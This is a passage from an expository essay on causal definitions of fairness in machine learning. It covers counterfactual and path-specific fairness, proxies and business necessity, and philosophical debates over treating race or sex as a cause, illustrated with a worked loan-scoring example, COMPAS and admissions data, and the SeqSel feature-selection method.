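Its gap is −8.56, of which −4.11 runs through savings and −4.44 through postcode. More than half of the deleted point has come back, mostly through postcode, which separates the two groups more sharply than savings does.

### Counterfactual fairness permits nothing

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed the strictest definition. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the protected attribute,

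P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

A is the protected attribute, X is everything else on file, and U is the background factors (the noise terms in the loan example). The left side describes the prediction for a person as she is. The right side describes the prediction she would have received if her attribute had been a′. Her background factors stay the same, but everything the attribute influences changes with it. This resembles the wide reading of the but-for test.

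Suppose an applicant from group B has savings of 9 and a postcode score of 4, so the officers would have scored her 9 + 8 − 1 = 16. To find her counterfactual score, the lender first works out her noise terms. The average group B applicant has savings of 6 and a postcode score of 3, so this applicant's U_S is 3 and her U_P is 1. The lender then changes her group to A and recalculates. She would have had savings of 13, a postcode score of 6 and a credit score of 25, the full 9 points higher.

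A prediction is certain to pass if it uses only variables that the protected attribute doesn't influence. No column in the lender's file qualifies, since group influences both savings and postcode. The lender can instead predict from the noise terms U_S and U_P, which group doesn't influence. The score 20 + U_S + 2U_P gives the applicant 25 in either group, because it counts the 3 she saves above what is typical of her own group.

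Kusner and colleagues tried this on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance test. They believed that race and sex influenced both inputs, so one model used only the part of each input that race and sex did not predict. Its typical error was 0.918. Another model inferred a hidden variable, the student's knowledge, and had an error of 0.929. The error was 0.873 for a model that used everything, including race and sex, and 0.894 for one that only left out race and sex.

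Leaving out the protected attribute can even create unfairness. In another of their examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that sets premiums by car colour alone therefore overcharges them. A linear model that uses both colour and race can correct for the group's preference for red cars and is counterfactually fair.

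The definition applies to each individual. A requirement of equal average predictions would be easier to check, but a model could meet it while strongly favouring half of a group and strongly harming the other half.

A lender might object that the applicant doesn't have savings of 13 and can't repay a loan with money she would have had if she belonged to another group. Kusner and colleagues argue that if group affects default only because people are penalized for things outside their control, default is an unfair basis for the decision. The choice between this definition and one that allows exceptions depends on whether one accepts that argument for savings.

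### Resolving variables and proxies

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) allows exceptions for whole variables. It defines a resolving variable as one that the protected attribute influences "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if a chain of arrows runs from the attribute to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. If savings is a resolving variable, the effect of −4 through savings may stay, but the −4 through postcode and the direct effect of −1 must be removed.

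They call this the sceptic's viewpoint, because every route is suspect until someone justifies it. The benevolent viewpoint accepts every route unless it passes through a proxy. They use "proxy" more narrowly than most people do, for a variable that someone has decided should not affect the prediction. A prediction R shows no proxy discrimination if, for any two values p and p′ of the proxy P,

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

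Changing the proxy's value must not change the predictions overall. If postcode is the only proxy, the lender must remove postcode's −4 but may keep the other −5, including the point for open prejudice. To remove that point as well, it could label the group box on the application form as a second proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues allow for this, since they distinguish race or sex as a concept from the recorded facts that stand for it.

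The two viewpoints differ most over features that nobody has considered. If the lender buys a new record of phone-bill payments, and an applicant's group influences those payments, the sceptical viewpoint forbids that influence until someone defends it, while the benevolent viewpoint permits it until someone objects.

Deleting a proxy doesn't always remove its influence. Suppose rents are higher in places with low postcode scores, so that each extra point of postcode score adds half a point to an applicant's savings. A model without the postcode column would still pick up postcode's influence through savings. To cancel that influence, the lender has to keep the column and replace savings with savings − 0.5 × postcode score.

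Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that no criterion based only on the data can always detect unresolved discrimination, because two graphs can produce the same data even when only one of them contains it.

### Judging each route separately

Labelling a variable as permitted or forbidden applies that label to every causal path through it. A lender might want to count an applicant's savings directly but not their effect through the better neighbourhood they can buy, and a single label on savings can't separate those two paths.

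Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, therefore define discrimination as an effect along particular forbidden paths. For the direct path, with one mediator M, the effect is

E[Y(a, M(a′))] − E[Y(a′)]

Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome if the attribute were a while the mediator kept the value it would have had under a′. In the loan example, the average group A applicant scores 20. Switching her to group B along only the direct route lowers her score to 19. Switching her along only the savings route, or only the postcode route, lowers it to 16.

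To support the definition, they quote a US appeals court, which said in 1996 that the central question in an employment case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". This is the narrow reading of the but-for test. The same kind of graph can therefore represent either reading, depending on which routes someone forbids.

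Nabi and Shpitser fit the model that best matches the data while keeping the forbidden effect between two chosen limits. They tried this on the COMPAS data, allowing race to affect the prediction through prior convictions but not directly. In an unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from white to Black multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. They limited this multiplier to between 0.95 and 1.05. Accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.4%, whereas deleting race from the model reduced it to 64.0%.

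Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, apply the idea to individuals. A decision is fair to someone if she would have received the same one had her attribute been different along the unfair routes only. For a single permitted mediator, *Causal Inference with Latent Variables* (2024) writes this as

E[Ŷ_U(M(t), T = t′) | W = w, T = t] = E[Ŷ_U(M(t), T = t) | W = w, T = t]

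Here T is the protected attribute, U is the individual and W is what the lender knows about her. M keeps its actual value on both sides, so any influence through M is allowed.

If the lender permits only the savings route, the applicant with a score of 16 keeps her savings of 9. Her postcode score rises from 4 to 6, she regains the point she lost to open prejudice, and her corrected score is 9 + 2 × 6 = 21.

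Chiappa and Gillam object that Nabi and Shpitser's method averages over every variable that the attribute reaches along an unfair route. It would replace the applicant's postcode score with a fair-world average of 5 and score her 19, ignoring that she lives in a higher-scoring place than most of her group. Nabi and Shpitser had defended this loss of information as unavoidable, arguing that using the available information as effectively as possible is what makes a prediction discriminatory. With the correction, the lender can avoid some of the loss if it knows the equations well enough to recover her noise term.

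### Admissible variables

Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Capuchin*, consider path-specific effects impractical because estimating them takes very strong assumptions. Their definition uses only interventions, meaning variables that someone sets to chosen values. A decision O is K-fair with respect to a protected attribute S if, for every value k of a set of other variables K,

Pr(O = o | do(S = 0), do(K = k)) = Pr(O = o | do(S = 1), do(K = k))

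A decision is interventionally fair if this equation holds for every set K, including the empty one. This definition permits no influence, and Salimi and colleagues regard it as too restrictive in practice. They also define justifiable fairness, in which the user names admissible variables and the equation must hold only for sets that contain all of them. If savings is admissible, the lender must close both the gap of −5 that remains when savings is held fixed and the gap of −1 that remains when savings and postcode are both held fixed.

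Testing so many sets catches opposite biases that would otherwise cancel out. In one example, a college admits students based on their hobbies. Department A admits 80% of its male applicants and 20% of its female applicants, while department B does the reverse. Overall, the college admits 32% of each sex, so the bias appears only when department is held fixed.

The same requirement rules out Chiappa and Gillam's correction. A lender that raises the applicant's score to 21 uses the formula savings + 2 × postcode score + 4G. If two applicants have the same savings and postcode score, the one from group B scores 4 points more. Path-specific counterfactual fairness requires this difference, because the group B applicant had to do better than most of her group to live where she does. Justifiable fairness forbids it, and the only linear formula it allows is one based on savings alone.

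The table shows how each choice would affect her. Where a formula leaves postcode out, it uses group A's average of 5 instead:

| What the lender removes | Formula | Gap left | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | savings + 2 × postcode − G | −9 | 16 |
| The direct route | savings + 2 × postcode | −8 | 17 |
| Postcode, as a proxy | savings + 10 − G | −5 | 18 |
| Everything but savings, without compensation | savings + 10 | −4 | 19 |
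| Everything but savings, by correction | savings + 2 × (postcode + 2G) | −4 | 21 |
| Everything | savings + 4G + 2 × (postcode + 2G) | 0 | 25 |

The two formulas that permit only savings differ by two points for her, but they leave the same gap between the groups, so a check on group averages could not distinguish them.

### How much influence may a permitted route carry?

The definitions so far say nothing about the size of a permitted effect. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, fill that gap. The user chooses a business-necessity set of permitted routes. If C_i(X, Ŷ) is the effect of the protected attribute X on the prediction along route i, and C_i(X, Y) is its effect on the real outcome along the same route, they require

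C_i(X, Ŷ) = 0 for every route outside the set

C_i(X, Ŷ) = C_i(X, Y) for every route inside it

This detects the problem in the retrained model from the start of the section. Suppose the lender permits the routes through savings and postcode but not the direct one. The retrained model has no direct arrow from group, so it passes a path-specific test of the forbidden route. But its permitted routes carry effects of −4.11 and −4.44, compared with −4 each in the old scores, which are treated here as the real outcome.

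The requirement is stronger if the lender treats repayment as the outcome instead. In the original loan example, postcode has no effect on repayment, so the lender could not let any influence pass through postcode even if it put postcode in its business-necessity set. The user therefore chooses which routes may carry influence, but how much each may carry depends on the actual causal effects.

The definition leads to demographic parity if no routes are permitted and to predictive parity if all of them are. Under predictive parity, people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. A prediction can't satisfy both kinds of parity unless the outcome is unrelated to group. Plečko and Bareinboim present them as the two ends of a scale. With three routes, the lender can choose from eight possible sets of permitted routes.

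They illustrate the method with an imaginary court that lets COMPAS reflect differences in age and sex between racial groups but nothing else. The table shows how many percentage points each route adds to the gap between non-white and white defendants:

| Route | Actual reoffending | COMPAS | Their adjusted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 | 6.0 | −0.7 |
| Through criminal record and charge | 5.1 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
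| Differences in age and sex | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

COMPAS fails on the first two routes. Even if the court had permitted the route through criminal record, the influence along that route would still be larger in COMPAS (7.7 points) than in reality (5.1 points), although the margins of error just overlap.

Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that the direct effect of race on the COMPAS score violates the doctrine of disparate treatment. That conclusion seems premature, because race is not an input to COMPAS. In a causal graph, a direct effect is any influence that doesn't pass through the other variables in the graph. COMPAS uses many questionnaire answers that this graph leaves out, and race could affect the score through those. A direct effect is therefore weak evidence that a tool used the attribute itself.

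Turning a probability into a yes-or-no decision can also enlarge a permitted effect. In the original loan example, the two groups' repayment rates differ by 20 points, entirely because of savings. A lender that approves savers and refuses everyone else creates a 40-point gap in approvals. *Mind the Gap* (2024) distinguishes weak business necessity, which allows a route to carry only the difference in probabilities, from strong business necessity, which also allows it to carry the extra difference that the cut-off adds.

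### Routes are not columns

All these definitions concern routes of influence, but a lender's file consists of columns. So far each column has been on a single route, so permitting the route through savings has meant much the same as permitting the savings column. Suppose instead that people with more savings can afford to live in higher-scoring places:

postcode score = 2.5 − G + 0.25 × savings + U_P

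The group averages are still 5 and 3, and postcode still accounts for −4 of the gap in credit scores. But half of that −4 now comes from savings, and the other half comes from group membership through routes such as segregation. If savings is a resolving variable, the −2 from savings is permitted and the other −2 is forbidden, but the postcode number in an applicant's file combines both influences.

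A yes-or-no list of features can't separate permitted from forbidden influence when one feature, such as postcode, carries both. The only options are to keep both influences or remove both. The surveys and search methods in earlier sections have the same limitation whenever they accept or reject whole features.

The lender can adjust the feature's values instead. Group membership lowers the postcode score by one point through the forbidden route, so the lender adds that point back and uses savings + 2 × (postcode score + G). The remaining gap is −6, all through savings. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) gives the general procedure. The model leaves a feature unchanged if the attribute doesn't influence it or influences it only fairly, and uses corrected versions of the rest. Predicting from noise terms is the extreme case, in which every feature needs a full correction.

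Both remedies require more than the graph, which shows only that group membership affects the postcode score. The lender also has to know how many points group membership takes off that score.

To separate the two influences, a lender also has to know each applicant's group when it scores her. Kilbertus and colleagues show that a model without access to the protected attribute generally can't remove the forbidden influence without also removing some of the permitted influence. Yet the law generally forbids lenders to use group as an input. A lender that uses group to separate the influences could therefore be committing disparate treatment, while one that leaves group out may have to drop postcode altogether.

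### Attributes with many values

Most of these formulas compare two values of a protected attribute, which suits a binary record of sex or race better than age. With 60 possible ages, a lender would have to compare 1,770 pairs for each route. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, use derivatives, or rates of change, instead. A forbidden route carries no influence if the derivatives along its arrows multiply to zero for every value of the attribute and the background factors:

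∏ ∂f_k / ∂v_{k−1} = 0

Here f_k is the equation for the kth variable on the route, and v_{k−1} is the variable just before it. For the postcode route in the first version of the loan example, the product is −2 × 2 = −4, so the route fails.

Derivatives and comparisons give the same answer for straight-line equations like those, but they can differ when an equation is curved. Suppose savings = 10 − (age − 50)²/100. People aged 40 and 60 both have savings of 9, so comparing them suggests that age makes no difference. But the derivative is 0.2 at age 40 and −0.2 at age 60, so age does affect savings.

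On a permitted route, the derivative at each arrow must match the corresponding derivative in the process that generated the data. In the paper's example, a model predicts reoffending from age, race and prior offences, and only the routes through prior offences are permitted. The model should reproduce how age and race affect the number of prior offences, and how prior offences affect reoffending, but age and race should have no direct effect on its prediction.

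This requirement is stricter than Plečko and Bareinboim's, because matching the total effect of a route is not enough. No prediction can meet both conditions if every arrow on a forbidden route also belongs to some permitted route, because blocking the forbidden route would distort a permitted one. Edström and colleagues provide an algorithm that builds a fair predictor when one exists, and otherwise lets the user trade one condition against the other.

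### Who supplies the permitted set?

None of these definitions itself determines which routes to permit. Kusner and colleagues take the protected attributes as given and permit no routes from them. In the approach of Kilbertus and colleagues, people choose which variables to label as resolving variables or proxies. Salimi and colleagues write that only users can decide which variables are admissible, and they include the list of those variables in the problem's definition.

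Some researchers suggest how to decide which causal paths are unfair. Nabi and Shpitser treat human intuition as the gold standard and call the choice "a domain specific issue". For example, a strength test may be a fair reason for hiring more men as builders, but not as accountants. Plečko and Bareinboim say that societal consensus and legal requirements usually determine the business-necessity set, though they call the set in their own COMPAS example arbitrary. In their earlier *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), they want domain experts, social scientists and policymakers to help build the causal model itself.

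These choices depend heavily on convention. In 1973, for example, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44.3% of the men who applied to its graduate schools and 34.6% of the women, largely because women tended to apply to more competitive departments. Kilbertus and colleagues, Chiappa and Gillam, and Salimi and colleagues all use this example and treat the path from gender through choice of department as acceptable. Someone who believed that women had been steered away from the less competitive departments could accept the same graph but forbid that path.

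*PopResume* (2026), which evaluates AI systems that screen résumés, comes closest to deriving the division between permitted and forbidden influence, and it starts from legal doctrine. It divides the variables between a protected attribute and a hiring decision into job-relevant qualifications, which correspond to business necessity, and demographic proxies, which correspond to redlining. Redlining is the practice of denying services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there. The method then measures the effect through each set. Since qualifications and proxies may influence each other, the result can depend on which set changes first, so the method averages the results from both orders.

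Legal doctrine distinguishes qualifications from proxies, but someone still has to decide which of the two a degree from a particular college is. Doctrine also covers things that no arrow in a causal graph represents, such as a lender's intention in choosing a feature, and the new federal credit rule depends on that intention.

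## Can race or sex be treated as a cause?

Every causal definition of fairness puts group membership at the start of a causal diagram and relies on an answer to what would happen if a person's group were different. Some statisticians and philosophers doubt that there is an answer when the group is a race or sex.

The statistician Paul Holland stated the best-known objection in 1986. In his framework, the effect of a treatment on a person u is

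Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

where Y_t(u) is her outcome with the treatment and Y_c(u) is her outcome without it. A cause must therefore be something that the same person could either receive or go without. A loan applicant might or might not get financial advice before she applies, but nobody can give her a different race that morning. Holland's slogan, which he shared with Donald Rubin, was "no causation without manipulation". On this view, someone who says that race causes refusals can only mean that race and refusals go together.

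Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose work on causal graphs most of this literature follows, thinks Holland is too strict in requiring that a cause be something people can manipulate. The moon causes the tides although nobody can move it. For Pearl, a causal claim needs a model of what would happen if a variable took another value, even if nobody could change it.

That answers the practical difficulty well. The stronger objection is about how much about the applicant would stay the same if her race were changed.

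### What would have to stay the same?

*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) takes its title from a 1984 television sketch. Murphy puts on white make-up and gets a $50,000 bank loan with no collateral, credit or identification. The sketch looks like an ideal experiment, since only his apparent race has changed.

Kohler-Hausmann argues that nobody can isolate race in this way. To measure the effect of race alone, everything else about the person must stay the same. But in the United States, race affects a child's medical care before birth, then her neighbourhood and her schools. By the time she applies for a loan, it has shaped much of what is in her file. Changing her race that day while keeping the file would require a past that never happened. Kohler-Hausmann compares this to asking how many people would have used the Washington metro on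 20 January 2017 if Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated. Many earlier events would also have had to go differently, and the question leaves open which ones.

One response is to reduce race to outward markers, such as skin colour or a name, that someone could change without changing the past. Kohler-Hausmann replies that race would then be like freckles. A lender that refused people with freckles would be irrational, but its policy would not call for a civil rights statute. Refusing Black applicants is a different kind of wrong because slavery and segregation gave skin colour a meaning that freckles lack. She concludes that calling a decision discriminatory both describes and condemns it, and so requires an account of what race is in a particular society and a moral view of how people should treat one another in light of that.

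A defender of causal methods can accept much of this. History explains why refusing someone for her skin colour is worse than refusing her for her freckles. Whether either one changed the lender's answer is a separate question, which an experiment can address. The argument is a stronger objection to counterfactuals about a whole life. In the loan example, the lender could work out what an applicant's savings would have been in the other group only by keeping her "noise terms" fixed, which treats part of her as unaffected by her group.

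### When the choice of department is part of the category

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) apply the objection to the causal graph itself. They distinguish causing something from constituting it, which means being part of what makes it what it is. A rock's being thrown causes a window to break, which is a separate event. The hydrogen and oxygen atoms in a water molecule constitute it rather than cause it. Removing one hydrogen atom leaves a hydroxide ion, which has different properties.

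They think social categories work similarly. Sunday Mass and the authority of the Pope are part of what Catholicism is, so it makes little sense to ask for the effect of being Catholic while holding those fixed. They argue that part of what it means to be a woman in the United States is likewise that people steer women towards some subjects and away from others. An arrow from sex to choice of department would then separate things that are partly the same.

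Their main example is the Berkeley admissions case. A simplified college with two departments shows what is at stake (the figures are invented):

| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 800 | 200 | 60% | 50% |
| History | 200 | 800 | 30% | 30% |
| Both | 1,000 | 1,000 | 54% | 34% |

The causal graph has two equations:

department = f(sex)

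admission = g(sex, department)

If everyone applied to maths, writing "male" instead of "female" on the form would raise an applicant's chance of admission by 10 points. If everyone applied to history, it would make no difference. If women still applied to the departments they chose and only the form changed, 36% of them would get in instead of 34%. So 2 points of the 20-point gap are a direct effect of sex, and the other 18 come through the choice of department.

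This calculation assumes modularity, which means that someone could change one equation without changing the other. Suppose women began applying to the two departments in the same proportions as men. Under this assumption, the college would admit 46% of them, because the maths department would still mark women down by 10 points. But the department may do so because its staff think of maths as a male subject, and they may think that partly because four in five applicants are men. If women applied as often as men, maths would no longer seem a male subject and the department might stop marking women down, in which case changing f would also change g.

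A modeller could try to repair the graph by adding time, with an arrow from this year's applicants to next year's attitudes. This works if the meaning of maths is separate from the pattern of applications and responds to it later. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would deny that the two are separate, since on their account the pattern of applications is already part of what sex means. More admissions data would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what a social category is.

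The scale of the change also matters. One woman who switches from history to maths doesn't alter what maths means, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individuals can depart from a pattern, so a Catholic who stops going to Mass may still be a Catholic. Their objection therefore counts more against predictions about a rearranged society than against asking how this year's maths department would treat the same applicant under two labels.

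They answer that even this narrow comparison depends on the wider pattern. If an admissions officer rejected people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them, that would be unfair, but it would be discrimination in the sense that matters for sex or race only if society also sorted people by their earlobes in education and work. So they conclude that the distinction between direct and indirect effects cannot decide what counts as discrimination. They would first draw a diagram of what makes up the category, then argue about which treatment is fair. They don't explain how a college or a lender would use that diagram to choose inputs.

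If group means race in the loan example, the objection applies to the split of the nine-point gap in credit scores. If the objection is right, segregated housing and unequal pay are part of what race is, so the −4 through savings and the −4 through postcode are not effects of something separate from those conditions.

### Which version of the applicant?

In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) consider a woman called Nora whose loan application is rejected. Someone claims that she would have got the loan if she had not been Latina. To check this claim, one has to choose a non-Latina Nora to compare her with. This Nora could have the same income and address as the real Nora, or the income and address the real Nora would probably have had in another group.

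In the philosophical tradition that David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker founded, a counterfactual claim is true if it holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours. But people who rank similarity differently can get different answers. A causal graph replaces the ranking with equations, but somebody still has to choose the variables and what they stand for. Such choices can change the result a lot. The loan applicant who scored 16 had a corrected score anywhere from 17 to 25, depending on which influences the lender removed and how.

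Kasirzadeh and Smart don't rule out counterfactuals. They list ten kinds of assumption that a builder should state, including what the builder takes race to be, whom the builder consulted about it, which worlds count as similar, and what is lost when race becomes a single variable. Stating them is useful because such choices are hard to see in a formula.

Their further argument is less convincing. They describe three views of race: that it is biological, that it doesn't exist, and that it is socially constructed. They argue that changing a person's race while holding everything else fixed may be possible only on the biological view, which they regard as scientifically outdated. But someone who thinks race is socially constructed can still ask what a lender would have done after reading a different name.

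### Changing what the decider sees

James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that researchers study perceived race. The lender, rather than the applicant, then receives the treatment, which is the lender's belief about the applicant's race. An experimenter can change that belief. The belief also forms at a definite moment, so researchers can hold fixed everything already in the applicant's file.

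Experiments with changed names follow the same logic. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés, some under names such as Emily Walsh and Greg Baker and others under names such as Lakisha Washington and Jamal Jones. Résumés with white-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, differences in qualifications can't explain the result.

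This approach makes a claim about a particular decision-maker defensible. An experimenter could detect the one point that the loan officers took off everyone in group B by comparing pairs of applications with the same savings and postcode but different names, assuming the officers judged group by name. The experimenter could not detect the other eight points this way, because savings and postcode are the same within each pair.

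Changing the name on an application is an even more limited test when an algorithm makes the decision. If the model's inputs include neither name nor group, changing the name can't change the prediction. A lender that decides by postcode alone would pass the test even if its approval rates differed widely between groups.

Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, apply the idea to machine learning. A decision process meets their basic requirement, causal parity, if

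E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = 0

where Y(1) and Y(0) are the decisions that follow from perceiving someone as a member of one group or the other. They insist that researchers specify what changes the perception. An experiment that changes names measures only the discrimination that names trigger, and one that changed applicants' postcodes might give a different result.

Researchers must also say when the perception happens. Suppose interviewers give women lower scores because they are women, and the firm then hires only by interview score. Men and women with the same score have the same chance of a job, so an analyst who holds the score fixed will find no discrimination. She will find it if she places the perception before the interview. She could go back further, to school or college, but she would have fewer facts to hold fixed and would need stronger assumptions. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that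 their approach depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events".

The choice of moment can matter in court. The US Department of Justice accused the sheriff's office of Alamance County, North Carolina, of discriminating against Latino drivers, and its expert analysed 20,059 traffic-stop forms. The department lost the case in 2015. The judge was unpersuaded, partly because the analysis left out facts that emerged after the stop, such as how drivers behaved towards the police. Kohler-Hausmann points out that an officer has usually seen the driver by then, so the officer's account of the driver's behaviour may reflect discrimination. Holding that behaviour fixed could therefore hide the discrimination the department was trying to prove.

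### What does a name change in the reader's mind?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived*, object that a perception of race is not one isolated belief. They imagine a society that believes in witches, where an anthropologist shows people a woman moving her lips and waving a stick. A pointed hat changes what viewers think she is doing, even though her movements are identical. With the hat, they see a witch casting a spell, and without it, they see someone talking to herself.

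They give a similar example about prosecutors who read the files of two people with no previous arrests, one Black and one white. A prosecutor who believes that Black people are more likely to be arrested over a lifetime may find the Black person's clean record more surprising, and so more impressive. Matching the two people on past arrests can therefore make them differ in how impressive their records seem. A similar problem arises if police arrested both people in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, because the white person may seem out of place there.

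Names have this problem too. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite studies in which Black-sounding names led people to assume a lower social class or a criminal record. If an employer assumes that an applicant named Lakisha is poor because they think she is Black, that assumption is part of how they respond to her race. Yet researchers often treat class as a nuisance to remove from the comparison. To decide which assumptions to remove, a researcher needs a view about which ones an employer may fairly act on.

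This changes what a name experiment proves, but the experiment still shows that the name altered the employer's answer. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say they don't dispute the moral conclusions of much of this research, but they think those conclusions rest on a shared conviction that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same response. That conviction is easy to accept for two identical résumés but harder to apply when a study finds no difference. Gaebler and colleagues found in 2022 that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and white people with similar files at similar rates. This shows fair treatment only if similar files should lead to similar charges, even when earlier police discrimination affected what the files contain.

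### Can perceived race save counterfactual fairness?

Kusner and colleagues also appeal to perception in defence of counterfactual fairness. Kasirzadeh and Smart say that Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause, because experimenters can intervene on an aspect of it, such as perceived race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people don't agree on what a perception of race is either, so the same problem arises for perceived race.

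In the law school example of counterfactual fairness, race influences applicants' earlier grades and test scores, so the definition lets those change along with race. An experiment that changes an admissions officer's belief about an applicant's race can't alter grades the student earned years ago. It therefore supports only the direct arrow from race to the decision, but counterfactual fairness also needs the arrows from race to grades and scores.

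They could instead imagine changing how everyone had perceived the student since birth. That change would affect her grades, but it would again raise Kohler-Hausmann's question about what would remain of the same person.

### Splitting race and sex into parts

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that researchers treat race as a "bundle of sticks". Race as a whole may be impossible to change, but it includes elements such as name, dialect and neighbourhood, and a researcher can pick one that is both relevant and changeable. Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson had made a related proposal for health research, which was to ask how much of the gap between Black and white Americans would remain if both groups had the same distribution of family and neighbourhood wealth.

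This covers the parts of the loan example that a name experiment misses. If a grant raised group B's average savings to group A's, the gap in credit scores would shrink from nine points to five. A government could in principle test that claim, and we can understand it without imagining an applicant of another race.

Kohler-Hausmann objects that changing one component of race, such as wealth, may change the others. If Black and white Americans had equal wealth, race might no longer mean what it does now, and its other effects might change too. The objection is strong when the change covers a whole country, but much weaker for a grant to a thousand borrowers, which would change their savings while leaving the meaning of race about the same.

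Naftali Weinberger's 2023 proposal concerns signals, variables that reliably track an attribute nobody can change. A name on a résumé is a signal of race. An experimenter who changes the name can learn whether an employer responds to the signal, without claiming to have changed anyone's race. Saying that an employer responds to a signal is more modest than making a claim about perception, because experimenters control what an employer reads but not what the employer then believes.

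The signal account also suits algorithms, because a builder can change any entry in a file and run the model again. Changing "Dockside" to "Hillside" would turn a refusal into an approval at the lender that uses only postcode, so this test catches a proxy that a name swap would miss. But savings also carry information about group, so a lender that approves only savers is responding to a signal. The test can't show whether that lender responds to savings as a sign of group or as a means of repaying.

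Suk and Lyu (2026) develop the idea of components for exam questions in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*. A question may be unfair if students of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly because of their group. On the SAT, the US college admissions test, a maths question about basketball in the 1980s had the largest gap between the sexes, with about 27% more boys than girls answering correctly. A New York algebra question from 2019 required students to know how many wheels a bicycle and a tricycle have, which could confuse someone still learning English.

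Suk and Lyu don't ask how a girl would have done as a boy. They ask how she would have done with the exposure to sport that is typical of boys. In the method they build on, a treatment A has one component, A_Y, that affects the outcome directly and another, A_D, that works through a mediator. The effect of the direct component is

E[Y(A_Y = 1, A_D = a) − Y(A_Y = 0, A_D = a)]

where a is the fixed value of the other component. The standard illustration is a cigarette, which contains nicotine and other substances. Nobody has to smoke a nicotine-free cigarette for the question to make sense, as long as someone could make one.

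The two components never vary separately in the recorded data, because the method treats everyone in a group as having the same value of both. To separate their effects, analysts have to rely on assumptions or run a new experiment. The experiment is easy for exam questions, because a test-maker can replace the basketball court in a question with a garden and see whether the gap between groups closes.

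This reply rescues more than the others because it identifies something a person could fix. It works well partly because a maths test has an agreed purpose. Suk and Lyu define the unfair component as one that is irrelevant to what the test measures, and few people would argue that knowing about tricycles is part of algebra. A lender that applied the same rule would drop postcode and keep savings. That would not satisfy someone who objects to using savings because of how the gap in savings arose, since a test of relevance ignores the gap's origin.

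## How do algorithms select features by causal tests?

A lender that has decided to let savings influence its decisions still has to turn that judgment into a list of inputs. It might be able to buy hundreds of other facts about its applicants, and it will rarely have a causal graph that covers them all. Galhotra and colleagues designed SeqSel for this situation, an algorithm that selects features without constructing the graph.

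SeqSel relies on conditional independence tests, which check whether two variables are still related when others stay fixed. In the loan example, postcode is independent of repayment given savings, because people with the same savings repay equally often wherever they live.

The user gives SeqSel the protected attributes, the admissible variables, the target the model will learn to predict, and the candidate features. The admissible variables are inputs from the start. SeqSel then looks for candidates it can add without letting the protected attributes influence the prediction except through the admissible variables.

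### Two phases of testing

Phase one keeps a candidate X if

X ⊥ S | A′ for some set A′ of admissible variables

where S stands for the protected attributes, ⊥ means "is independent of", and A′ may be empty. Candidates that fail go on to phase two, which keeps X if

X ⊥ Y | A, C₁

where Y is the target, A is all the admissible variables and C₁ is the features kept in phase one. A candidate passes phase two if it adds nothing to what the other inputs already reveal about the target. SeqSel drops the rest.

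Suppose savings is the only admissible variable, group and sex are both protected, and the target is whether loan officers approved past applicants. The officers favoured people with savings, long-standing customers and people from Hillside. The lender is considering three more features (the new figures are invented):

| Candidate | Among applicants with savings | Link to past approvals, given savings and years | Result |
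|---|---|---|---|
| Five or more years with the bank | 60% of both groups and both sexes | Not tested | Kept in phase one |
| Applied online | 60% of women, 40% of men | None | Kept in phase two |
| Lives in Hillside | 72% of group A, 8% of group B | Approved more often | Dropped |

Years with the bank is related to group overall. If 20% of people without savings are long-standing customers, then so are 56% of group A and 40% of group B. But the difference disappears among people with the same savings, so the feature passes phase one.

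The application channel passes phase two only because sex has no other connection to past approvals. If group B applied online more often than group A, the channel would help predict who lived in Hillside, and therefore whom the officers approved. SeqSel would then correctly drop the channel along with postcode, because a model could use the channel as a substitute for postcode.

### Why the result should be fair

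Galhotra and colleagues aim for a version of interventional fairness that fixes only the admissible variables. When all applicants' savings are set to the same value, changing their group or sex must not change the distribution of predictions.

For the features kept in phase one, the argument takes one line. If Ŷ is the prediction and c is a set of values for those features,

P(Ŷ | do(S), do(A)) = Σ P(Ŷ | c, do(A)) × P(c | do(S), do(A))

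where the sum runs over every c. The first factor doesn't involve S because the model uses only A and c. The second doesn't change with S because those features are unrelated to S once the admissible variables are fixed. So the prediction doesn't change either.

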